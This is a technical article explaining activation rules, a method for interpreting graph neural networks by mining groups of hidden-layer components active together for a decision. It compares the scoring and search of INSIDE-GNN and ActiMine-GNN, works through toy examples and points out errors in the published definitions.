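# Activation rules: mining groups of hidden-layer components that are active together for a neural network's decision

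## What an activation rule is

An activation rule is a claim that a group of internal units in a trained neural network tends to be active together when the network gives a particular answer. A small collection of these rules, drawn from every internal layer, is meant to summarize the whole model by showing which features it has built up in training and which answer each feature goes with.

Luca Veyrin-Forrer, Ataollah Kamal, Stefan Duffner, Marc Plantevit and Céline Robardet developed the method for graph neural networks, which take graphs as input. A graph is a set of points (nodes), some of which are joined by edges. The usual example is a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Their 2021 preprint, *On GNN explanability with activation patterns*, used the term "patterns" for what they later called rules. Journal papers followed in 2022. *On GNN explanability with activation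 rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024; the date is that of the freely available copy) describes INSIDE-GNN, the algorithm that mines the rules. *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) adds DISCERN, which generates an example graph for each rule. *ActiMine-GNN*, which Raj and Mileo presented at a workshop in October 2025, uses a different way of finding the rules.

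A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights set during training, and passes every result through a simple function. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. The list of numbers that a hidden layer computes is a vector, and each entry is a component (many papers say neuron or hidden unit). In the networks discussed here, the simple function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. So for any given input, a component is either zero or positive, and it counts as active if it is positive. At the end, the network computes a score for each possible answer, called a decision class, and outputs the class with the highest score. The work on activation rules deals almost entirely with two classes, class 0 and class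 1, which might represent whether or not a molecule causes mutations.

### How a graph convolutional network reaches a decision

The atoms in a molecule have no natural order, and their number varies between molecules, so an ordinary network, which needs a fixed-length list as input, cannot process a molecule directly. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), introduced in 2017, instead computes a vector for each node, here an atom, and updates it from the node's neighbours.

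A node starts with a vector that encodes nothing but its label. If a dataset has 14 kinds of atom, the starting vector has 14 entries, with a 1 in the place for this atom's kind and 0 everywhere else. Every layer then applies the same recipe to every node. It takes the previous layer's vectors for the node and its neighbours, adds them up with weights that are smaller for well-connected nodes, multiplies the sum by the layer's weight matrix, and applies ReLU:

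$$\mathbf{h}_v^{\ell}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\mathbf{W}_\ell\sum_{w\in\mathcal{N}(v)}\frac{e_{w,v}}{\sqrt{d_v\,d_w}}\;\mathbf{h}_w^{\ell-1}\Big),\qquad d_v=\sum_{w\in\mathcal{N}(v)}e_{v,w}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_v^{\ell}$ is the vector of node *v* at layer ℓ, and $\mathbf{W}_\ell$ is that layer's weight matrix. $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of neighbours of *v*, including *v* itself, $e_{w,v}$ is the weight of an edge (1 in a plain graph), and $d_v$ is the total weight of the edges at *v*. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues print the vector of *v* inside the sum where the neighbour's vector belongs. This must be a slip, since the neighbours' vectors would otherwise not enter the calculation. Raj and Mileo print the formula with the neighbours' vectors.

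In a chain of three atoms, a–b–c, with every edge weight equal to 1, *d* is 2 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c, because each atom counts as its own neighbour. At the first layer, the sum for b is 0.41 times a's starting vector, plus 0.33 times b's own, plus 0.41 times c's. The sum for a includes only the vectors of a and b, so c's label does not affect a yet. At the second layer, the sum for a includes b's updated vector, which contains a contribution from c, so c's label now affects a.

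Each further layer extends the reach by one edge. At layer ℓ, a node's vector depends on the nodes within ℓ edges of it, and those nodes, with the edges among them, form the node's ego-graph of radius ℓ. (There is one small exception: the number *d* for b counts the edge from b to c, so a's vector at layer 1 does respond to how many edges b has, though not to what lies at their far end.) An analyst can use the ego-graph to narrow the search for a component's meaning. If a component is active at some atom in layer 2, whatever activated it lies within two bonds of that atom, and in a three-layer network no component can respond to a shape that extends more than three edges from its centre.

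The network makes one decision for the whole graph, so it has to pool its node vectors into one. Raj and Mileo use global mean pooling, which averages the vectors over all the nodes, and their network computes the class scores from that average. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues do not name the pooling step in their account of INSIDE-GNN, but their networks have the same number of layers and components as those of Raj and Mileo, and the two papers report identical accuracies on the three datasets they share.

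### From vectors to zeros and ones

To look for components that are active together, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues first stack one layer's vectors for all the nodes of all the graphs into a matrix and replace every positive number with 1. The result is the layer's activation matrix, $\widehat{H^{\ell}}$, whose entry $\widehat{H^{\ell}}[v,k]$ is 1 when component *k* is active at node *v* and 0 when it is not.

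The matrix has one row per node and one column per component. For a dataset of 1,000 graphs with 25 nodes each and a network with 20 components per layer, each layer's matrix has 25,000 rows and 20 columns. Raj and Mileo allow a cut-off other than zero for each component, which they choose using validation data. With any cut-off, the matrix does not record how strongly a component fired.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy example of four small graphs, G1 to G4, with 21 nodes between them, and a third layer that has only six components. The network puts G1 and G2 in class 1, and G3 and G4 in class 0. This is the activation matrix:

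| Graph | Network's decision | Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| G2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
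| G2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| G3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| G3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| G4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
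| G4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The rule and its support

An activation rule A → c consists of a set A of components from one layer and a decision class c. A node matches the rule if every component in A is active at that node, and a graph matches if at least one of its nodes does. The support of the rule is the set of matching graphs to which the network gives class c:

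$$\mathrm{Supp}(A\to c)=\{\,G : \mathrm{GNN}(G)=c \text{ and some node } v \text{ of } G \text{ has } \widehat{H^{\ell}}[v,k]=1 \text{ for every } k\in A\,\}$$

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues give the rule {1, 6} → class 1 as an example. Components 1 and 6 are both active at nodes 1 and 3 of G1 and at node 2 of G2, and nowhere else in the matrix. The network puts both graphs in class 1, so the support of the rule is {G1, G2}, which contains every graph in that class.

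Component 1 alone separates the two classes here. It is active only in G1 and G2, and the rule {1} → class 1 would have exactly the same support, while component 6 is active at some node in all four graphs. The first five rows of G4 match those of G1 except that component 1 is inactive. The set {2, 6} matches nodes in G1, G3 and G4, so {2, 6} → class 0 has the support {G3, G4} and {2, 6} → class 1 has the support {G1}. The definition allows both rules but does not rank them, so the method uses a score to choose which rules to keep.

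Rules from real networks are longer than the toy examples. On BA2, an artificial dataset in which the network has to tell two small shapes apart, one of the two most discriminating rules INSIDE-GNN found consists of components 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15 of 20. It matches 474 of the graphs the network puts in class 1 and 16 of those it puts in class 0. Rules normally show a strong tendency towards one class, with a few exceptions like these 16 graphs.

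The class c in the definition is the class the network outputs. If the network wrongly labels a harmless molecule as mutagenic, that molecule goes into the support of the rules for "mutagenic". This is the right choice for a method meant to describe the network, including its mistakes. At least as printed, Raj and Mileo's definitions instead use the dataset's labels to measure how strongly a pattern is associated with a class. The difference is negligible when the network gets 99% of its graphs right, but considerable when it gets one in five wrong, because a pattern can then be strongly associated with the true label and only weakly with the network's output, or the other way round.

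A graph counts once toward a rule's support, however many of its nodes match. G1 has two nodes that match {1, 6} and G2 has one, but each counts once. In a protein graph with 268 nodes, a single match would count as much as a hundred. In a network with mean pooling, by contrast, each of those nodes contributes 1/268 of the average. A rule can therefore occur in almost every graph of both classes and still match far more nodes per graph in one class, a difference that affects the network's average but not the support. Raj and Mileo define support as the share of all nodes that match, whatever the class, which for {1, 6} in the toy example is 3 of 21, or 14%. Under their definition, support can be low even for a pattern present in every graph of a class.

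Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues justify their focus on active components by arguing that the network combines them along the path to its decision. This must be true in a limited sense, because a component at zero adds nothing to the next layer's sums. But an active component may be multiplied by a weight close to zero in the next layer, or another component may cancel it out, so it can be active without making any difference. The definition of an activation rule doesn't check for this. A rule records which components are active together when the network gives a particular output, which is a correlation. Other evidence is needed to show that those components drive the decision.

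### Whether the other components must be silent

The papers appear to define a match differently. In the INSIDE-GNN paper, a node matches a rule if all the rule's components are active, whether or not other components are active too. The condition printed in Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' journal paper on DISCERN is stricter. It requires the node's row to agree with the rule on every component from 1 to K, so all components outside the rule would have to be zero.

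The toy example shows that the method follows the looser reading. Under the strict one, a node would match {1, 6} only if its row were exactly 1 0 0 0 0 1, and none of the 21 rows is. Nodes 1 and 3 of G1 also have component 2 active, and node 2 of G2 also has components 3 and 5 active. The support would therefore be empty, but Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues give it as {G1, G2}. In *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, a shorter paper on DISCERN from the same group, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues state the looser condition explicitly, requiring every component in the rule to exceed zero and leaving the others unrestricted.

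A follow-up by Kamal, Vincent and colleagues, *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations*, repeats the strict wording. But one of the search methods it adds lets a rule mark each component as active, inactive, or "loose", meaning that the rule doesn't constrain it. The extra states would be pointless if every component outside the rule already had to be inactive. So the looser reading is almost certainly the intended one throughout. It is also convenient, because adding a component to a rule can only reduce the set of nodes that match it.

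### What a set of rules is meant to add

When Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues began their work, most methods for explaining graph neural networks explained one decision at a time. These methods mark the part of a graph, called the mask, that seems to matter most for the output. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues grant that masks do well on the usual measures, but object that users tend to misread them by holding everything inside the mask responsible for the decision. For example, a mask that covers a stretch of carbon atoms makes carbon look important. If carbon is just as common in the rest of the molecule, its presence in the mask is no evidence that carbon affected the decision.

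The alternative at the time was XGNN, which generates one prototype graph for each class that makes the network's score for that class as high as possible. This describes the model as a whole, but Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues object that it presupposes a single pattern behind each class. If a network has learned several unrelated reasons for putting a molecule in the same class, a single prototype will show one of them or a blend.

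According to Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues, XGNN and most mask methods also share a limitation. These methods feed graphs to the network and track how the output changes, but don't examine the hidden layers. A rule set is an attempt to use those layers. It can hold several rules for the same class, so it need not assume one pattern. It can also hold rules from each layer, so an analyst might follow how simple features in the first layer give way to more specific ones in the third. The researchers want a small number of rules to account for all the graphs, but they don't require any single rule to separate the classes well.

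The short DISCERN paper describes the intended user as a scientist who has a network that predicts well and wants to find out what it has learned, hoping to learn something about the field. A chemist learns nothing from being told that components 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15 are active together until a further step links that group to a recognisable piece of a molecule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and built DISCERN because of it.

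### The networks and datasets

Most of the evidence on activation rules in graph networks comes from the same experimental setup. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues trained a GCN with three layers of 20 components on each of six datasets. They used 80% of the graphs for training, 10% for choosing the settings and 10% for testing.

BA2 is the artificial dataset. Each of its graphs is a random Barabási–Albert network, in which a few nodes have many edges. Each graph also contains a small shape, which is a ring of five nodes in class 0 and a "house" (a square with a triangle for a roof) in class 1. The nodes have no labels, so the classes differ only in how the nodes are connected. The graphs in the other five datasets are real molecules. In the AIDS dataset, the class indicates possible activity against HIV. In BBBP it indicates passage through the blood–brain barrier, and in Mutagen it indicates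 mutagenicity. DD and Proteins consist of protein structures.

| Dataset | Graphs in class 0 / class 1 | Average nodes per graph | Kinds of node label | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Share of the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 500 / 500 | 25 | none | 0.995 | 0.970 | 0.500 |
| AIDS | 400 / 1,600 | 15.7 | 38 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.800 |
| BBBP | 389 / 1,251 | 24.1 | 13 | 0.855 | 0.787 | 0.763 |
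| Mutagen | 2,401 / 1,936 | 30.3 | 14 | 0.815 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| DD | 681 / 487 | 268 | 90 | 0.932 | 0.692 | 0.583 |
| Proteins | 663 / 450 | 39 | 3 | 0.754 | 0.768 | 0.596 |

The last column is calculated from the class sizes. Calling every molecule in BBBP permeable would be right 76.3% of the time. The network is right on 78.7% of the test graphs, a difference of roughly four molecules out of about 164. The network may still have learned something about permeability, because accuracy doesn't measure this well when the classes are so uneven. But even a rule set that described the network perfectly could be a poor guide to the chemistry.

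The DD network classifies 93.2% of the training graphs correctly but only 69.2% of the test graphs, so much of what it learned holds only for the proteins it was trained on. Rules mined from it may well reflect peculiarities of those proteins along with any general patterns. Only the BA2 and AIDS networks clearly learned their tasks, and BA2 is the only one of the six datasets built with a known right answer.

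## Measuring how interesting a rule is

The definition of an activation rule allows far more rules than anyone could read. A layer of 20 components has 1,048,575 non-empty sets of components, and a rule can pair any of them with either class. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues keep at most ten rules per layer and class, so the score used to pick them matters a great deal.

### Support, confidence and lift

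The oldest scores come from association rule mining, a branch of data mining that grew out of the study of shopping baskets. A shop might find that customers who buy bread and butter also tend to buy jam. For activation rules, a graph takes the place of the basket and the network's decision takes the place of the jam. Support counts the cases a rule covers. Confidence is the share of the matching graphs that belong to class c, and lift divides that share by the overall share of class c:

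$$\mathrm{conf}(A\to c)=\frac{\text{matching graphs in class } c}{\text{all matching graphs}},\qquad \mathrm{lift}(A\to c)=\frac{\mathrm{conf}(A\to c)}{\text{share of all graphs in class } c}$$

A lift of 1 means the pattern carries no information about the class. In the toy example, {1, 6} matches G1 and G2, both in class 1, so the rule {1, 6} → class 1 has a confidence of 1. Half of the four graphs are in class 1, so the rule's lift is 2. The set {2, 6} matches G1, G3 and G4, so the rule {2, 6} → class 0 has a confidence of 2/3 and a lift of 1.33.

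These scores are easy to compute and understand, but a list ranked by them is full of near-duplicates. Dropping a component from a rule never loses a match, so the 62 smaller sets inside the six-component BA2 rule all match the same 490 graphs, usually along with a few more. If the full rule clears a support threshold, all 62 clear it too, and many will have nearly the same confidence. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues criticize earlier work by Tran and d'Avila Garcez, who mined association rules from another kind of network, the deep belief network, for producing so many patterns that most of the results were unusable.

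Support also favours patterns whose components are common. Two components that are each active at 90% of nodes will be active together at 81% of nodes even if they are unrelated. Counting graphs instead of nodes makes this worse, because a graph counts as a match if even one of its nodes matches. If two unrelated components are each active at 30% of nodes, they are active together at 9% of nodes, and a graph of 25 nodes then has about a 90% chance of containing at least one match.

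Lift corrects for a common class but not for common components, and its maximum value is lower for more common classes. In the AIDS dataset, 80% of the molecules are in class 1, so a perfect rule for class 1 has a lift of only 1/0.8 = 1.25, while a perfect rule for class 0 has a lift of 5. Neither confidence nor lift depends on how many graphs contain the pattern, so a pattern found in only three graphs, all of one class, scores higher than a pattern found in 474 graphs of that class and 16 of the other.

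Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995) argued that scores of this kind are incomplete, because how interesting a pattern is depends on the person looking at it as well as on the data. They called measures that take the person into account subjective. Such measures are difficult to define because they require writing down what the person already expects. *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness* (De Bie, 2010) proposed a way to do this, and *An Information Theoretic Framework for Data Mining* (De Bie, 2011) built it into a general account of what data mining is for. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues call this account FORSIED and took their score from it.

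### The background model

De Bie describes data mining as communication between an algorithm with access to a large table and a person with limited patience who wants to understand it. The algorithm sends the person patterns one at a time. A good pattern contains a lot of information that the person did not expect and takes little effort to absorb.

To measure the unexpected part, De Bie represents the person's expectations as a probability distribution over all possible tables. Nobody could write out such a distribution in full, so the person states only a few expectations, and a general principle determines the rest. For a table of zeros and ones, the usual assumption is that the person knows the row and column totals. In an activation matrix, these are the number of components active at each node and the number of nodes at which each component is active. A pattern that follows from the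 totals alone should then count as unsurprising.

Many distributions agree with the same totals. De Bie picks the one with the greatest entropy, $-\sum P\log P$, which is a measure of how uncertain a distribution leaves you. Any other choice would bring in some assumption that the person never stated. The solution has one number $\lambda_v$ for each node and one number $\mu_k$ for each component, and it assigns a table *D* the probability

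$$P(D)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{v,k}D[v,k]\,(\lambda_v+\mu_k)\Big),$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential of a sum is a product, so this expression splits into a separate factor for every cell of the table. The cells are therefore independent of one another, and each has the probability

$$P(v,k)=\frac{e^{\lambda_v+\mu_k}}{1+e^{\lambda_v+\mu_k}}$$

of holding a 1. De Bie stresses that the independence is a result of maximizing the entropy and not something he put in at the start. Another way to read the formula is that the odds of finding component *k* active at node *v* are a factor for the node times a factor for the component. A busy component at a busy node is very likely to be active, and a rare component at a quiet node is very unlikely to be.

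The model takes little computation to fit. De Bie had already derived it in *Explicit probabilistic models for databases and networks* (2009), and in the 2010 paper he shows that rows with the same total can share the same number. With 20 components, a node's total can only be a whole number from 0 to 20, so a matrix with 25,000 nodes needs at most 21 node values and 20 component values. Before this, researchers had tested patterns by shuffling the table many times while preserving its totals, then counting how often a pattern of the same strength appeared. A thousand shuffles cannot distinguish a probability of one in ten thousand from one in a million, and running that many for each candidate would take too long in a large search. With the model's formula, the search can compute the surprise directly.

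### From surprise to a score

The surprise of an event with probability *P* is $-\log_2 P$ bits. A coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and an event with a one-in-eight chance has a surprise of 3 bits. Because the background model treats cells as independent, the surprise of several components being active at one node is the sum of their separate surprises.

A graph may have several nodes that match a rule, and Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues count only the most surprising one. The information content of a set A over a group of graphs $\mathcal{G}'$ adds these up:

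$$\mathrm{IC}(A,\mathcal{G}')=\sum_{\substack{G\in\mathcal{G}'\\ G\text{ matches }A}}\ \max_{\substack{v\in G\\ v\text{ matches }A}}\ \sum_{k\in A}-\log_2 P(v,k)$$

Left to itself, this quantity would favour long rules, since each extra component adds surprise wherever the rule still matches. So they divide by a description length, which stands for the effort of taking the rule in. It is 0.6 for each component plus a fixed cost of 1. The result is the subjective interestingness:

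$$\mathrm{SI}(A,\mathcal{G}')=\frac{\mathrm{IC}(A,\mathcal{G}')}{0.6\,|A|+1}$$

In 2010 De Bie listed this ratio alongside three other measures and called it particularly promising. The 2011 paper suggests two alternatives. If a user can only cope with patterns up to a certain length, it suggests looking for the most informative pattern within that limit. It suggests subtracting the description length, instead of dividing by it, for users who want to know the whole table.

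So far the score is the same whichever class a graph belongs to. To find rules that go with a decision, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compute SI separately for the graphs the network puts in class c and for the rest, and subtract:

$$\mathrm{Score}(A\to c)=\omega_c\,\mathrm{SI}(A,\mathcal{G}^{c})-\omega_{1-c}\,\mathrm{SI}(A,\mathcal{G}^{1-c})$$

The weights ω compensate for unequal class sizes. The larger class has weight 1, and the smaller class has a weight equal to the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller.

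Once the search has found the rule with the highest score, the method assumes the person knows it. At every node that matches the rule, the algorithm sets the probability of each of the rule's components to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the rule now scores zero. Overlapping rules lose the surprise they share with it, which is how the method deals with near-duplicates. This update follows De Bie's theory exactly, because the cells are independent and learning that some hold a 1 does not change the probabilities of the others. After several updates, the background model is the same whatever order the rules were added in.

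### The toy rule worked through

This example calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how the parts combine. It simplifies the background model by using only the column totals, so a given component is equally likely to be active at every node. Component 1 is active at 5 of the 21 nodes and component 6 at 10.

A node that matches {1, 6} therefore carries

$$-\log_2\tfrac{5}{21}-\log_2\tfrac{10}{21}=2.07+1.07=3.14\text{ bits.}$$

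The set {1, 6} matches both graphs in class 1, which gives 6.28 bits. The description length is 0.6 × 2 + 1 = 2.2, so the ratio of bits to length is 2.86. No graph in class 0 matches, so there is nothing to subtract. The classes are equally large, so both weights are 1, and the rule {1, 6} → class 1 scores 2.86.

The shorter rule {1} → class 1 has the same support but only 2 × 2.07 = 4.14 bits. With a description length of 1.6, it scores 2.59. The longer rule scores higher even though component 6 does nothing to separate the classes. This makes sense for a reader who wants a description of class 1, because the longer rule also shows that component 6 is active alongside component 1 in both graphs. But the score would mislead a reader who took every component of a high-scoring rule to be a reason for the decision.

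The full maximum-entropy model, fitted to the same matrix, also uses the row totals. At the matching nodes of G1, where three components are active, it gives components 1 and 6 probabilities of about 29% and 58% of being active. At node 2 of G2, where four are active, the probabilities rise to 47% and 75%. G1 then contributes 2.6 bits and G2 contributes 1.5, for a total of 4.1 bits and a score of 1.86. The match in G2 contributes fewer bits because a node at which most components are active would match most rules anyway.

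### Errors in the printed definitions

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report a different result for this rule, 3.13 bits and a score of 1.42. The 3.13 bits are for both graphs together, so the closeness to the 3.14 bits per graph above is a coincidence. They read the probabilities from a table of the initial background model, and the table's columns appear to be in the wrong order.

In the activation matrix, components 1 to 6 are active at 5, 9, 10, 5, 13 and 10 nodes. In the probability table, the columns headed 1 to 6 add up to about 13.6, 10.4, 10.4, 9.4, 6.4 and 6.4. These columns run from the most common component to the rarest, so the one headed "component 1" almost certainly belongs to component 5. With the columns matched to the right components, the paper's probabilities give 3.85 bits and a score of 1.75.

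Even in the right order, the table is not quite the model that the paper describes. Each row should add up to the number of active components at its node, but the row for a node with four active components adds up to 4.17, and the row for a node with none adds up to 1.07. In De Bie's solution, the odds are the product of a node factor and a component factor, whereas in this table the probabilities are such a product. The errors are in an illustration with 21 nodes and are not evidence of a fault in the software that mined the real networks.

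Taken literally, the printed definition of support removes the score's penalty for rules that match the wrong class. The score subtracts the interestingness of the rule A → c among graphs in the other class, but the support of A → c contains only graphs of class c, so the subtracted term is always zero. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues repeat the same definitions in the DISCERN paper.

They cannot have meant the definition literally. Their proof of an upper bound on the score sums over matching graphs in both classes, and their counts for the six-component BA2 rule include 16 graphs from the other class, which the literal definition excludes. Their worked example doesn't show the problem because {1, 6} has no match in class 0. But with column totals as background, the rule {2, 6} → class 0 scores 2.08 if you ignore its match in G1 and 1.04 if you subtract it.

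The formula for information content has a smaller error. It takes the maximum over all the nodes of a graph, but the accompanying text and the worked example take it only over nodes that match the rule. The restriction is necessary because, without it, nodes where a rule doesn't apply could keep its score high after the update.

### The choices behind the number

De Bie's framework lets the user choose the background model and how to measure a pattern's description length. INSIDE-GNN fixes both in advance, so "subjective" here means relative to a single hypothetical user, who knows how often each component is active and how many components are active at each node, but not which components tend to be active together.

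The independence assumption describes a trained network poorly. In the toy matrix, component 5 is active at all 10 nodes where component 3 is active, while independence would predict about 6. De Bie expects the algorithm to correct such gaps as it runs. If the background model omits something the user would have expected, the first few patterns will be dull, but the model will include them once the algorithm has reported them.

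The subtraction between classes weakens this repair. The set {3, 5} matches all four toy graphs, so with column totals as background it scores zero for either class. The algorithm therefore never reports it and never adds the link between components 3 and 5 to the background model. Every later rule containing both components still gets full credit for two surprises, although anyone who has noticed the link would expect the second from the first.

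With the full model, which also uses the row totals, {3, 5} → class 1 scores about 0.7 even though the set is present in every graph. G3's only matching node has four active components, so that match has little effect on the score, while the other three graphs each have a match at a node with fewer active components. A rule can therefore favour one class because its matches there are at nodes with fewer active components, even if it doesn't occur in more graphs of that class.

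De Bie's 2011 paper outlines a different way to account for classes. The background model would describe the labels the user expects, given the data, and a pattern would be interesting if it changed those expectations. This would measure surprise about the decision itself, whereas INSIDE-GNN measures surprise about the activations and uses the decision only in the subtraction.

The penalty of 0.6 per component is a subjective choice. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues say that it expresses a slight preference for shorter rules, and their DISCERN paper cites Deng for the advice to tune this value to favour shorter or longer patterns. An extra component raises the ratio only if it adds more bits than 0.6 times the current ratio. For {1} → class 1 in the toy example, that threshold is 1.55 bits and component 6 adds 2.14, so the longer rule scores higher. The shorter rule would score higher if the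 penalty were more than about 1.07 per component.

They also state that the fixed cost of 1 doesn't affect the ranking. This is true only when comparing rules of the same length. In the toy example, a fixed cost below 0.56 would put {1} ahead of {1, 6}. The ranking depends on the cost of a component relative to the fixed cost, so changing either number can change the ranking.

The information content of a rule counts particular cells at particular nodes, and the update assumes that the user now knows those cells, but the description length covers only the list of components. A user who reads "components 1 and 6 are active together in class 1" has not learned which nodes these are. The description length is also the same whether the rule matches 5 graphs or 500. The score therefore favours widespread rules, which suits a method meant to summarize a whole model, but the ratio is no longer a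 true measure of compression.

The class weights have a simple effect that is hard to see in the formula. Let $p_c$ be the share of the graphs in class c that match the rule, $b_c$ the average number of bits per matching graph in that class, and *N* the number of graphs in the larger class. The score then works out as

$$\mathrm{Score}(A\to c)=N\cdot\frac{p_c\,b_c-p_{1-c}\,b_{1-c}}{0.6\,|A|+1}$$

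The weights turn counts of graphs into shares of each class. In the AIDS dataset, where class 1 is four times as large as the other class, a rule that matches 30% of each class with the same average surprise in both scores zero. Without the weights, it would score well for class 1 because that class has more molecules.

Scores grow with the size of the dataset because the factor *N* remains, yet Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use the same minimum score of 10 for all six datasets. Suppose a rule has six components, each active at half of the nodes, so that it carries 6 bits per graph in both classes. On BA2, with about 500 graphs in each class, the rule reaches a score of 10 if it matches 1.5 percentage points more of one class than of the other. On Mutagen, with about 2,400 graphs in the larger class, a difference of a third of a percentage point is enough. For comparison, such a rule would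 score about 600 if it matched 474 graphs in class 1 and 16 in class 0.

The low threshold helps to explain why some of the rules that INSIDE-GNN returned match graphs from the two classes about equally often. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues say these rules capture general properties of the graphs, which may be right. But a rule labelled "class 1" need not have much to do with class 1, so readers of a rule set should check how many graphs each rule matches in each class.

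### How ActiMine-GNN ranks patterns

Raj and Mileo return to the older scores. They start from patterns, which are sets of components that are active together on at least a minimum share of all nodes. For each layer, they try minimum shares from 1% to 10% in steps of 1% and keep the highest that still leaves 100 patterns. They then rank these patterns by confidence, require a lift above 1, and keep the top 100 per layer.

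The method reduces duplicates by keeping only closed sets. A set is closed if adding any other component would reduce the number of nodes that match it. In the toy matrix, {3} is not closed because adding component 5 loses no nodes, so the method keeps {3, 5} instead.

Raj and Mileo also apply Holm's correction to guard against chance findings. About half of all patterns with no real link to the class will have a lift slightly above 1 by chance. Holm's procedure sorts the patterns by p-value, the probability of a link at least this strong arising by chance. With 1,000 patterns and an error rate of 5%, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/1,000, the next below 0.05/999, and so on until one fails. Raj and Mileo do not name the test that produces the p-values.

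They also describe a background model built only from the column frequencies. Multiplying the frequencies of a pattern's components gives the support expected if the components were independent. They note that a deviation from this expected support indicates a link beyond chance, but the ranking they describe doesn't use the deviation. In their overview of the method, they mention filtering by a maximum-entropy model only as an option.

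The toy matrix shows how the two approaches differ. Six closed sets occur only in class 1, and all of them contain component 1. The last two columns give the INSIDE-GNN score before and after the algorithm reports {1, 6}, with column totals as background. Four graphs are too few for a significance test, so the table compares only the rankings.

| Set | Matching nodes (of 21) | Matching graphs | Confidence | Lift | Score at first | Score after {1, 6} |
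|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 5 (24%) | G1, G2 | 1 | 2 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| {1, 6} | 3 (14%) | G1, G2 | 1 | 2 | 2.86 | 0 |
| {1, 3, 5} | 3 (14%) | G2 | 1 | 2 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| {1, 2, 6} | 2 (10%) | G1 | 1 | 2 | 1.56 | 0.44 |
| {1, 3, 4, 5} | 2 (10%) | G2 | 1 | 2 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| {1, 3, 5, 6} | 1 (5%) | G2 | 1 | 2 | 1.44 | 0.52 |

Confidence and lift do not distinguish between these six sets. With a minimum support of 10%, ActiMine-GNN would keep the first three and discard the rest (2 of 21 is just under 10%). With a minimum of 1%, it would keep all six, although they are largely variations on component 1. INSIDE-GNN gives higher scores to the two sets that cover both graphs. After it reports {1, 6}, the sets {1, 2, 6} and {1, 3, 5, 6} lose most of their value. The highest-scoring of the six is then {1, 3, 4, 5}, which describes two nodes of G2 that the first rule did not cover.

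The two rankings treat coverage differently, and the difference is clearer on larger datasets. The BA2 rule that matches 474 graphs in class 1 and 16 in class 0 has a confidence of 0.967. A hypothetical pattern that occurs at five nodes in each of 50 graphs, all in class 1, has a confidence of 1 and matches 250 of the 25,000 nodes, or exactly 1%. If the threshold is 1%, ActiMine-GNN ranks this pattern above the BA2 rule, even though the rule covers nearly the whole class. If both had the same length and surprise per graph, INSIDE-GNN would give the pattern about a ninth of the rule's score.

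Counting support by node can also remove a perfect rule before the ranking starts. A pattern that appeared at one atom in each of the 389 BBBP molecules that do not pass the blood–brain barrier, and nowhere else, would separate the classes completely. But it would match only 389 of about 39,500 atoms (0.985%), so even a minimum support of 1% would discard it. INSIDE-GNN has no minimum share of nodes, and such a pattern would be among its highest-scoring rules. ActiMine-GNN is therefore better suited to finding features spread over many atoms than chemical groups marked by a single atom.

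## Searching for the best rules

INSIDE-GNN has to search about a million sets of components (2<sup>20</sup>) for each combination of layer and class. Each extra component doubles the number of sets, so a layer of 40 components has about a trillion, and a layer of 64 has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Scoring a set requires finding the nodes that match it, out of 25,000 nodes in BA2 and about 313,000 in DD.

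Finding the best ten rules as a group would be much harder still, since there are about 4 × 10<sup>53</sup> ways to choose ten sets from about a million. INSIDE-GNN therefore picks its rules one at a time, searching each time for the best next rule.

### Pattern explosion

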